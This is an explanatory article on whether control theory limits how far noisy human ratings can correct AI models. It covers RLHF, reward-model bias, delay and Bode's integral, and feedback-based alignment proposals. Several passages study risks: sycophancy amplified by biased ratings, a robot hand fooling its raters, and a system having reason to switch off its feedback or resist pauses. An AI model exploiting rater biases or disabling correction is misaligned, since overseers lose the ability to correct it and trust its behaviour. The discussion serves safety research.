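# Limits on correcting AI models with noisy human feedback

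## Feedback loops, human ratings and the question of a limit

A feedback loop measures a system's output and uses the measurement to correct the system. A household thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the setting on a dial and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Developers correct AI language models in a broadly similar way, using people's ratings of the models' answers in place of temperature readings. Those ratings contain errors. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, has exact results on how a loop passes on its sensor's errors, but how far those results apply to AI models is an open question.

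### A thermostat with a bad thermometer

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C, but its thermometer reads two degrees high. Every ten minutes, the thermostat adds enough heat to close a fixed fraction of the gap between the reading and the setting. The room loses one degree between corrections. If the thermostat closes a quarter of the measured gap each time, the room eventually reaches 15°C after each correction. Closing half the gap brings it to 17°C, and closing the whole gap brings it to 18°C, where the thermometer reads 20°C. Stronger correction, up to the whole gap, therefore holds the room closer to 18°C, which is still two degrees below the setting. With an accurate thermometer, the same three fractions would bring the room to 17°C, 19°C and 20°C.

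The room is the *system* in this loop, the dial setting is the *target*, the thermometer is the *sensor*, and the heater is the *actuator*, the device that changes the system. The heat loss is a *disturbance*, meaning anything that pushes the system away from its target. The *gain*, written g, is the fraction of the measured error that one correction step is meant to remove, so the three settings above have gains of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

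*Delay* is the time between a change in the system and the correction that responds to it. If the temperature reading arrives twenty minutes late, the heater keeps warming a room that is already warm enough, and with a high gain the temperature swings above and below the target. Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* illustrates the danger of high gain with a public-address system, which squeals if the amplifier is turned up too far because sound loops from the speakers to the microphone and back.

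*Feedback control systems*, a set of lecture notes by Boyd, gives the example of a heater that adjusts continuously to keep a plate at 150°F. Each watt of power warms the plate by one degree, and the controller adds ten watts for every degree the plate falls short. A stray five watts of heat would warm an unregulated plate by five degrees, but with feedback the plate warms by only 0.45 degrees, because the loop divides the error by eleven (one plus ten). The loop also passes ten elevenths of any sensor error into the plate's temperature, so a thermometer that reads two degrees high would leave the plate about 1.8 degrees too cold. The share of the disturbance that remains and the share of the sensor error that gets through add up to one. On sensor error alone, Boyd rates a heater without feedback "much better than closed-loop system!" because it doesn't use the sensor.

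### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model to answer people usefully rather than merely continue text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the language model.

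To collect feedback, a developer takes a model that already writes fluent answers, samples two responses to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

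The next step turns these choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. The developer then trains a second neural network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Its output is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that the designers want, which nobody observes directly. Developers use a reward model because human ratings are, in the words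 of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), "costly, slow, and inconsistent", while a reward model can score responses that no person has read.

The parallel with the thermostat fails at one point because only differences between scores matter. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high leaves the room at the wrong temperature, but a rater who overrates every response by two points does no harm. Zhao proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The harmful errors in RLHF are those that favour some responses over others.

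In the last step the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses earn more proxy reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this one, where π is the model after correction, π₀ the starting model and r̂ the proxy reward:

maximize over π:  E[r̂(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

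E stands for the average over the responses that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), summed over all responses y

Divergence is measured in nats. If the corrected model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The number β is the correction strength, and a larger β gives the penalty less weight. (Many texts, including Zhao's, use β for the weight on the penalty, so a large β there means weak correction.) A developer can also set a hard cap on the divergence, called a *divergence budget* K, and maximize the proxy reward within it.

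The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β·r̂) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer to a prompt 10% of the time and a frank answer otherwise, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. Flattery then rises to 23% of answers with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 5. The calculation is the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or a mistake by the raters.

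Developers use the penalty partly because they expect such mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as a way to stabilize learning when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. The reward model learned from responses written by an earlier model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes how the language model, as it changes, can move into regions where the reward model is less reliable, so that optimization amplifies the reward model's errors.

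### Other ways of correcting a model

*Best-of-N* uses the same reward model without changing the language model. For each prompt, the system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Like β, N controls how strongly the system optimizes for proxy reward, and a larger N tends to return higher-scoring responses. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the starting model, so the divergence from that model is at most ln N.

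For programming and mathematics, an automatic checker can replace the raters. The developer runs tests on the code, or a proof checker on the proof, and rewards the model when the work passes. Checkers have errors too, but Shapira and colleagues attribute a checker's bias to bad specification, and bias in a reward learned from ratings to the people who gave the ratings.

*Online fine-tuning* repeatedly updates a model using its users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the reward signals for a model update. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, turns users' interactions with its current model into rewards and produces a new version every five hours.

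*Runtime steering* changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text so far. A steering method adds another list, the steering vector, to push them in a chosen direction, and the steering coefficient sets the size of the push. In a feedback version, a probe (a small classifier that reads the activations) determines when to push and how hard. A method that adds the same vector every time, without measuring anything, is what engineers would call open-loop control.

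In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. The table extends this comparison to the other two methods.

| Part of the loop (thermostat) | RLHF | Online fine-tuning | Runtime steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| System (room) | The model's distribution of responses | The deployed model | The model's activations during one response |
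| Target (dial setting) | High true reward | High true reward for current users | Activations that produce the wanted behaviour |
| Disturbance (heat loss) | Unwanted habits from earlier training | New kinds of request; side effects of earlier updates | Prompts that push the model off course |
| Sensor (thermometer) | Raters' choices and the reward model fitted to them | Users' reactions | A probe, if the method has one |
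| Actuator (heater) | Changes to the weights, or selection among N responses | Changes to the weights | A vector added to the activations |
| Delay (late reading) | Time from rating to corrected model | Time from reaction to next version | Up to a few words of text |
| "Tighter" correction (higher gain) | Larger β, K or N | Larger or more frequent updates | Larger steering coefficient |

RLHF only partly fits the description of a feedback loop. A thermostat stops heating when its reading reaches the set temperature, but a reward model has no target score, so a higher score always counts as better. The reward model also stays fixed during a single round of RLHF while the language model changes. Human ratings can reflect those changes only when developers collect new ratings on the new model's responses. Casper and colleagues note that developers do repeat the steps of RLHF in practice.

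### Random and systematic error

A rater's error is *random* if it is independent of the response, given the response's true quality. It is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response or the prompt, such as whether the answer agrees with the user. For labelled data in general, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly distinguishes random error, which makes labels vary in no consistent direction, from systematic error, which distorts them predictably.

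When people judge the same thing twice, they sometimes contradict themselves in ways that look random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to compare pairs of chatbot responses they had already compared, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties and assume that each judgment independently matches the person's settled preference with some fixed probability, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80%. Errors of that kind average out, so a majority of five such judgments would match the settled preference 94% of the time, and a majority of nine would match it 98% of the time.

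A preference for flattery can be a systematic error in human ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to a sycophantic AI, which takes the user's side, with their reactions to an AI that did not. Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. The published version of the study had more than 2,400 participants, according to Stanford (2026). Adding participants makes the estimate of this difference more precise but does not reduce the difference itself. The ratings are accurate if the designers want whatever pleases users in the moment, but a reward model fitted to them has learned the wrong preference if the designers want good advice.

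Inconsistent raters can also be biased. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that disagreement is mostly random when raters understand the task in the same way, hold stable views and face a well-designed questionnaire. They then removed the least consistent raters from two sets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would tend to cancel out, so shifts this large suggest that the unreliable raters also leaned in particular directions.

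A systematic error becomes *exploitable* when it raises a response's rating and the model can learn to trigger it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The Pearson chapter tells a similar story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated.

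### Is there a limit?

The question is whether correcting a model harder on ratings with errors like these must eventually stop improving it. In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself), Millidge (2025) argues that frequent measurement and correction can keep a changing model near its target even if its initial values were slightly off. Shapira and colleagues show that when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highest, stronger optimization makes the model more sycophantic. In the model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the number of comparisons in the data limits the achievable improvement, however large the divergence budget is.

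## What control theory proves about noise and delay

When a feedback loop obeys linear equations, control theory gives exact answers about how strong the corrections should be. Several of these answers are derived starting from the same line of algebra.

### Why S and T add up to one

The standard loop diagram in Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* works as follows. A controller receives the gap between the target r and the sensor's reading, and drives the system. A disturbance d adds to the system's output, which makes the total output y. The sensor adds an error n, so the reading that returns to the controller is y + n. Let L, the *loop gain*, stand for the controller and the system together, that is, for how far they move the output per unit of measured gap. Then

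y = d + L · (r − y − n)

Collecting the y terms and dividing by 1 + L gives

y = S·d + T·r − T·n,  where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

S is the *sensitivity*, the share of the disturbance that remains after feedback. T is the *complementary sensitivity*, the share of the sensor's error that ends up in the output. The two fractions have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it, so S + T = 1 for any controller. Boyd's heater has L = 10, so S is one eleventh and T is ten elevenths.

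T multiplies both the target and the sensor's error. Turning a thermostat down by two degrees has the same effect on a room as a thermometer that reads two degrees high, because the controller receives only the difference between the target and the reading, which is the same in both cases. A loop that follows its target closely must therefore follow its sensor's error just as closely.

### Slow disturbances and fast noise

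Chen's *Essentials of Control Systems* presents the conflict as one between two design goals, since L must be large to suppress disturbances but small to keep out sensor noise. Engineers still build good control systems because L can be large for some signals and small for others.

Control theorists treat every signal as a mixture of sine waves, from slow to fast. A system is *linear* if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each, and *time-invariant* if its response is the same whenever the input arrives. A system with both properties turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, changing only its size and timing. L, S and T therefore each have a complex number as their value at each frequency, whose magnitude gives the change in size and whose angle gives the shift in timing.

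S and T sum to one at every frequency, but their magnitudes need not. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, note that the two magnitudes cannot both be below one half at the same frequency. Both can be large, however. If L = −0.5 at some frequency, then S = 2 and T = −1, so the loop doubles the disturbance and lets in all the noise.

Disturbances usually change slowly. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives the example of a road's slope, which pushes a car away from its set speed for as long as the hill lasts. Sensor noise usually changes much faster. Dahleh and colleagues therefore recommend a loop gain that is large at low frequencies and falls at high ones. The loop then removes most of the disturbance and barely responds to high-frequency sensor readings, which are mostly noise.

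This arrangement does not remove a constant sensor bias. Such a bias has a frequency of zero, where the designer has made L largest and T closest to one. Many controllers use *integral action*, meaning they keep adding up the measured error and increase their correction until it disappears. Åström calls this magic because if such a loop settles, its error must be zero. But only the measured error has to be zero, so the room with the bad thermometer would still settle at 18°C.

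### One loop in numbers

A small example shows what the gain does to each kind of error. Take a system that stays wherever the last push left it, and let x(t) be its distance from the target at step t. The sensor reads x(t) + n(t), the controller subtracts a fraction g of that reading, and a new disturbance d(t) arrives:

x(t+1) = (1 − g)·x(t) + d(t) − g·n(t)

The thermostat with the bad thermometer is this loop with d = −1 and n = 2, if we record the temperature just before each correction.

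Now let d and n be random, with averages of zero, variances σd² and σn², and no connection between one step and the next. Once the loop has settled, the variance V of x is the same before and after a step. So V = (1 − g)²V + σd² + g²σn², which rearranges to

V = (σd² + g²σn²) / (g(2 − g))

The formula holds for gains between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots the target by more than the original error, so the swings grow without limit. The table uses σd² = 1 and σn² = 4, so the sensor's typical error is twice the size of a typical disturbance.

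| Gain g | Variance from disturbances | Variance from sensor noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 0.21 | 5.47 |
| 0.39 | 1.59 | 0.97 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 12.00 | 13.33 |

With a gain of 0.1, sensor noise has little effect, but the loop removes disturbances so slowly that they accumulate. With a gain of 1, it removes each disturbance in one step but passes the sensor's entire latest error into the system. The best gain lies between these values, where the slope of V is zero. This condition gives σn²·g² = σd²·(1 − g), or 4g² + g − 1 = 0 with these numbers, so g = (√17 − 1)/8 ≈ 0.39.

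This is also the *Kalman gain*. The Kalman filter is a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, and its gain is the weight it puts on each new reading. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* gives the general recipe. The filter keeps a running figure P for the variance of its prediction error. For a quantity that drifts at random, the recipe becomes

next P = σn²·P/(P + σn²) + σd²,  gain = P/(P + σn²)

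The first term in the formula for P is the uncertainty left after a reading, and the second is the uncertainty added by drift since then. With the variances above, P settles at (1 + √17)/2 ≈ 2.56, and the gain settles at 2.56/6.56 ≈ 0.39.

Both figures match the loop because the filter's prediction error obeys the same equation as x. Nudging an estimate towards a drifting system takes the same arithmetic as nudging a drifting system towards a fixed target. The match also means that no linear controller, even one with a long memory, could bring the variance below 2.56, because the Kalman filter has the smallest error of any linear filter that uses only past and present readings.

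Economists arrived at the same rule in a different way. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* describes Milton Friedman's 1956 proposal that people forecast their income from a weighted average of past income, with weights K, K(1 − K), K(1 − K)² and so on. John Muth later showed that this kind of forecast is the best available when the quantity drifts at random and each observation of it is noisy. With K = 0.39, the latest observation gets 39% of the weight and the one before it gets 24%. A lower K spreads the weight over more observations, so more of the random error cancels out.

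The best gain depends on the ratio of the two variances. If the noise variance were 100 instead of 4, the best gain would be about 0.1. With a noise variance of 0.25 it would be about 0.83, and with a perfect sensor it would be 1.

### What a constant bias does to the same loop

Suppose the sensor also reads too high by a fixed amount b. The average of x then settles at the value m that satisfies m = (1 − g)m − g·b. The solution is m = −b, so at every stable gain g, the system ends up on average b below its target.

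The gain affects only how soon this happens. With g = 1, the loop absorbs the full error in one step. Absorbing 90% of it takes five steps with g = 0.39, 22 with g = 0.1, and 230 with g = 0.01. Someone who watched a low-gain loop for only a few steps could easily conclude that the low gain had solved the problem.

Choosing a different gain does not help either, because the bias adds b² to the average squared error at every gain. The best gain is still 0.39, but with b = 2 the lowest achievable average squared error rises from 2.56 to 6.56. Switching the correction off would keep the bias out, but the variance would then grow by one at every step and pass 6.56 at the seventh.

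A filter cannot estimate the bias from the readings and subtract it, because the readings contain only the sum x + b. The bias fails TU Berlin's test for whether a filter can track a hidden quantity of this kind. A system two units too high with an accurate sensor produces the same readings as a system on target whose sensor reads two units high. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, but another instrument would help. Seron and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an inverted pendulum on a moving carriage. A filter can in principle infer the pendulum's angle from the carriage's position, but any filter that does so is extremely sensitive to error, so they advise measuring the angle directly.

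The gain g drops out of the average error only if the system's deviation stays the same without correction. Suppose instead that the system multiplies its own deviation by a at each step, so that a = 1 is the loop above. The size of the average error is then g·b/(1 − a + g). If a = 0.8, the system drifts back towards the target without correction, and at a gain of 0.1 the average error is only a third of the bias. Boyd's heater behaves this way, since the plate cools when the power is off. If a = 1.2, the deviation grows without correction. The loop then needs a gain above 0.2 to be stable, and at a gain of 0.4 the average error is twice the bias.

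### Bode's integral and the waterbed effect

S + T = 1 applies to one frequency at a time. A result that Hendrik Bode published in 1945, in a book on amplifiers, links all the frequencies together. In its modern form it reads

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Doubling disturbances over one band of frequencies therefore offsets halving them over another band of equal width. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing S down at some frequencies makes it rise at others.

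The theorem has conditions, and whether model training meets them is a separate question. The loop must be linear, time-invariant and stable, and the system must also be stable without feedback. L must also fall off more steeply than 1/ω at high frequencies. Chen remarks that practical mechanical systems usually meet this last condition, at least roughly. A motor, for instance, turns a force into a position, and it barely moves when the force reverses very quickly.

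If a loop's gain doesn't fall fast enough at high frequencies, feedback can reduce disturbances more than it amplifies them. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the example of a loop whose gain falls only as 1/ω, for which the integral is −π/2. The paper shows that for systems stable without feedback, the integral depends on how much faster feedback makes the system respond. Boyd's heater is a still more favourable case, in which feedback divides disturbances of every frequency by eleven, but only because the example treats the plate as warming instantly. Seron and colleagues show that adding any delay to a loop whose gain falls as 1/ω returns the integral to zero, so reduction and amplification balance again.

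Loops that act in discrete steps have even less room, because their fastest possible signal flips sign at every step and the integral therefore runs over a finite range of frequencies. Chen describes the waterbed effect there as "more inevitable". In the worked loop, suppose a disturbance adds to the output only in the step when it occurs, unlike d, whose effects persist. If it alternates between +1 and −1, the loop amplifies it by a factor of 2/(2 − g), which is 1.05 at a gain of 0.1, 1.24 at 0.39 and 2 at 1. At a gain of 1, the controller reads +1 and subtracts one, but by then the disturbance has become −1, so the output is −2.

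The loop corrects slower disturbances better. With a gain of 1, it reduces any that take more than six steps to complete a cycle, while with a gain of 0.1, it reduces only those that take more than about twenty. Stronger correction reduces disturbances over a wider band of frequencies but amplifies those outside the band more.

Seron and colleagues use the discrete version to derive a lower bound on the worst amplification under any linear controller. If a designer cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over the slowest tenth of the frequency range, meaning cycles of twenty steps or more, the loop must amplify disturbances at some other frequency by a factor of at least 1.29. If the designer wants the same reduction over the slower half of the range, that factor rises to at least 10.

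### The price of instability

In an unstable system, deviations grow when nobody corrects them. If a deviation grows as e^(pt), Bode's integral equals π·p instead of zero, so amplification must outweigh reduction. Each additional unstable mode adds its own term to the integral. In the discrete example, if uncorrected deviations doubled at every step, the two bounds of 1.29 and 10 would rise to 2.8 and 40.

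In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture first given to control engineers in 1989, Stein (2003) explains what this means in practice by treating the integral as a conservation law. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger: "For every ditch dug somewhere, a mound is deposited somewhere else."

In a continuous system, nearly all the dirt has to fit below the frequency up to which the loop can be relied on, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*. The hardware sets this limit, whatever controller the designer picks, because metal bends, computers sample only so often and valves take time to open. In theory, the range of frequencies is infinite, so a designer could spread the dirt in a layer too thin to matter. Stein objects that this would require physical equipment to behave precisely as designed at very high frequencies, which it does not.

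When a person balances a stick on one hand, a short stick falls faster than a long one, with p = √(g/length), where g is gravitational acceleration. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a human controller at about two cycles per second. Even if the person spreads the amplification evenly, Bode's integral implies a sensitivity of at least 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. At such values, minor imperfections are enough to make the stick fall.

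The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem. Its designers accepted mild instability at supersonic speeds, which made the aircraft severely unstable at subsonic speeds, with p as high as 6 per second. The flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good performance up to 3 radians per second. The instability added π × 6 ≈ 18.8 to the integral of log sensitivity, and the performance target added another 3. Spread evenly over a bandwidth of 40, that total gives a sensitivity of about e^0.55, or 1.7, close to Stein's figure of 1.75.

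A loop's *phase margin* is how much extra lag it can take before it becomes unstable. Military rules required a margin of 45 degrees, but Stein's best realizable design reached 35. Several teams had searched for an acceptable controller with advanced design software and found none. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. Åström gets a ceiling of 36 degrees from a different short calculation, and comments that this calculation could have saved millions of dollars. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p.

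Available bandwidth can also shrink during operation. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft, crashed while landing in 1989. Stein cites press reports that its control laws became unstable when the control surfaces could not move as fast as commanded. A surface with limited speed keeps up with small commands but lags behind large ones, so the loop has the least bandwidth when it needs the largest correction.

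### How delay caps the gain

So far the controller in the worked loop has used the current reading. If each reading arrives m steps late, and we leave out noise and disturbances, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−m)

Such a loop settles if and only if its gain is positive and below 2·cos(mπ/(2m+1)), which equals 2·sin(π/(4m+2)). Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits this condition to Levin and colleagues and to Kuruklis. Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup quote a more general theorem that gives the sine form directly.

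The limit comes from the edge of stability, where the loop oscillates steadily instead of settling or blowing up. Substituting x(t) = e^(iωt) into the equation gives e^(iω) − 1 = −g·e^(−iωm). The two sides first have the same angle at ω = π/(2m+1), and they then have the same magnitude if g = 2·sin(ω/2).

| Delay in steps (m) | Gain must stay below | Steps per oscillation at the limit |
|---|---|---|
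| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 |

With a delay of one step and a gain of exactly 1, a system that starts one unit off target cycles through the values 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. When the system reaches zero, the controller is still responding to the previous reading of 1, so it pushes the system past the target.

Delay also increases the variance at gains well below the limit. With the earlier variances of 1 and 4, a delay of one step lowers the best gain from 0.39 to about 0.29 and raises the variance at the best gain from 2.56 to 3.66. At a gain of 0.9, it raises the variance from 4.3 to 31.

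A better controller can avoid the cap on the gain, though it can't remove the delay itself. If it records its past corrections and allows for those that the readings don't yet show, it won't correct the same error twice. With a delay of one step, the best such controller reaches a variance of 3.56, which is the earlier floor of 2.56 plus 1 for the disturbance that occurs after the sensor takes its reading. Each further step of delay adds another 1.

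Continuous loops have a similar limit. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of course notes on loops with one input and one output, starts from the best possible case, in which the output follows the target perfectly but θ seconds late. Then T = e^(−iωθ) and S = 1 − e^(−iωθ). For slow signals, |S| is roughly ωθ, so feedback stops helping at a frequency of about 1/θ. By the exact formula, a thermostat whose readings arrive twenty minutes late cannot reduce disturbances that rise and fall in less than two hours.

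In an unstable system, a deviation growing at rate p increases by a factor of e^(pτ) during a delay of τ seconds. Åström shows that the peak of the sensitivity function S must be at least this large, and he recommends keeping pτ below about a third for a comfortable margin. Under that limit, the shortest stick that a person with a nervous-system lag of 0.07 seconds can balance is about half a metre long. A camera-based controller with a lag of 0.02 seconds could balance a four-centimetre stick.

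## The view that continual feedback makes alignment workable

Engineers use feedback loops to fly unstable aircraft and run power grids, despite the proven limits of feedback control. Some researchers think feedback could also work for *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers want. Millidge argues this for models that keep changing, either because they learn after release or help design their own successors.

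### Correcting the course instead of perfecting the launch

Millidge imagines engineers who want to reach Mars but have never thought of feedback. They point the rocket as precisely as they can and let it coast. Turbulence and small variations in thrust shift its angle slightly, and by the end of the journey it is millions of kilometres off course. Scientists in that world could show that no launch would be precise enough and wrongly conclude that nobody can reach Mars. Real spacecraft get there because they measure their course and correct it on the way.

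Millidge argues that much of the pessimism about recursive self-improvement repeats this mistake. It assumes that developers must give the first system exactly the right values, because any small error will grow from one generation to the next. Millidge agrees that relying on perfect initial values would fail, but expects repeated measurement and correction to succeed, and claims that this approach has three benefits.

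On this view, continual feedback makes the starting point matter much less. Suppose each round of self-improvement multiplies a model's deviation from its target by 1.2. An initial deviation of one unit then grows to 38 units in 20 rounds. If developers also subtract 40% of the deviation each round, the multiplier falls to 0.8, and only 0.01 units remain after 20 rounds. An initial deviation ten times larger would leave 0.1. Millidge accepts that some starts are too bad to rescue, such as a rocket launched straight at the ground, but thinks current models such as Claude are probably good enough starting points.

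Feedback also tolerates errors in the designer's understanding of the system. In the same example, the deviation still dies away if each correction has between just over half and almost five and a half times its intended effect. Millidge adds that a system held near its target behaves almost linearly, which makes the next correction easier to get right.

The third benefit is that a controller can be far simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat works without simulating the air currents in a room, and hunger and thirst regulate the behaviour of complex animals fairly well. If this holds for AI, people using today's models could keep much more capable ones aligned.

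Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, draw the same lesson from the history of engineering. Engineers could not fully describe a jet engine or a chemical reactor mathematically, but they could measure a few important quantities and correct them. Amo Alonso and Pavone also argue that training alone cannot guarantee good behaviour, because no developer can list in advance every situation a model will meet.

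### Feedback on what people want

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had earlier applied control theory to a different part of the problem. Shah compares a complete specification of human values to a plan for driving a car from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The plan would have to account in advance for the weather and every other vehicle, and the specification would have to cover how to act in every future situation. Shah proposes using new information about what people want as feedback. The disturbances, in this analogy, are changes in people's values as technology changes their lives.

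Shah thinks any proposal for a long-lived AI system needs some way to learn what people want in radically new circumstances, though a person needn't approve the system's actions every few moments. Shah also notes that the comparison with driving a car fails because people, unlike a driver who knows the destination, don't fully know what they want from AI, so someone must also look after how they find out. And a system that maximizes its current estimate of human values has a reason to switch off the feedback, since a revised estimate would lead it to pursue something else.

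Shah expects AI tools to help people understand what they are judging when the questions become too hard for them to answer alone. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that such help would always be enough. A dog can tell its owner whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it cannot give useful advice on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. People might be in the dog's position if self-improvement produced a system that understood the world through concepts they could not grasp.

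### What the loop would need

Millidge lists four things developers would need to run such a loop. The first is sensors, meaning tests that cover as many kinds of misalignment as possible and run quickly enough to keep up with the model. These could include behavioural evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and inspection of the model's internal activations. Developers have an advantage over most engineers because they can read every weight and activation of their models, but they cannot yet interpret most of them. Millidge expects full observability to require significant advances.

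The loop also needs actuators, which are ways to change the model, such as further training, steering vectors or direct edits to the weights. Their effects need not be precisely predictable, but each adjustment must move the model in the intended direction, and a larger adjustment must move it further. Together, the actuators must also cover every direction in which the model can drift. They can fail to provide this coverage. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a test in which a controller tried to set the formality of text from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by giving it corrections in conversation. After five turns, the levels of formality that the controller could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts covered barely half of the range.

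Corrections can also interfere with one another. Retraining changes the model that faster controllers, such as those acting on its activations, were designed to control. Engineers use established methods to coordinate slow and fast control loops in aircraft and factories, but Amo Alonso and Pavone write that nobody has yet applied these methods to the controllers they describe.

Third, developers need a target and a way to calculate how far the model is from it.

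The last requirement is a short delay. Delay limits how strongly a feedback loop can correct while remaining stable, and its effect depends on how much the system changes while the controller waits. A stick keeps falling while the person balancing it reacts, but a model's weights stay fixed while developers run their tests, so Millidge proposes pausing the model after each round for as long as the tests take. A mostly aligned model should accept the pause, or at least not resist it. Even if developers could not pause the process, Millidge thinks rounds lasting weeks or months would leave time for people to take part.

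Pausing gives people time to finish slow tests, but it doesn't help with judgments that are too hard for them however long they have. Conitzer warns that either the speed of self-improvement or the complexity of the judgments could push people out of the loop. Tests run during a pause also reveal only the failures that someone thinks to test for, and Conitzer doubts that researchers clearly anticipated several of the safety failures that appeared in leading models over the past two years.

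### Perrier's toy model

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should make much more use of formal control theory. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from computer hardware up to effects on society, and asks what people can measure and control at each. A toy model links two of these layers, training and behaviour. The model's weights form a vector w, which changes at each step of training:

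w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

Here u is the update chosen by the controller, and ξ is random noise, which arises because each training step uses only a small sample of the data. Developers observe the model's behaviour through a single number y, such as a toxicity score:

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

The vector c specifies how much each weight contributes to the score, and v is measurement noise that averages zero. The controller is designed to keep y close to a target y*, with penalties for large weights and large updates.

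Control theorists call this a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem, and its standard solution has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state of the system from the noisy scores, and a regulator makes a correction proportional to that estimate. Engineers can design the two parts independently and the combination will still be optimal, a theorem called the *separation principle*.

A numerical example can track only the score's distance from its target and omit the penalty on large weights. Training noise adds a variance of 1 to the true score at each step, and measurement noise has a variance of 4. The filter's gain is then 0.39, as in the earlier loop with these variances. If a squared unit of correction is penalized twice as heavily as a squared unit of distance, the best regulator removes half of the estimated distance at each step. When the filter expects the score to be on target and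 the reading is two points high, the filter raises its estimate by 0.78 points and the regulator removes 0.39 points. The response is cautious because more than half of the two-point gap is probably noise.

This solution depends on knowing c and on the noise averaging to zero. In practice, developers know the weights exactly but don't know how billions of them combine to produce behaviour. A biased toxicity scorer would also leave the model off target, just as the bad thermometer left the room too cold.

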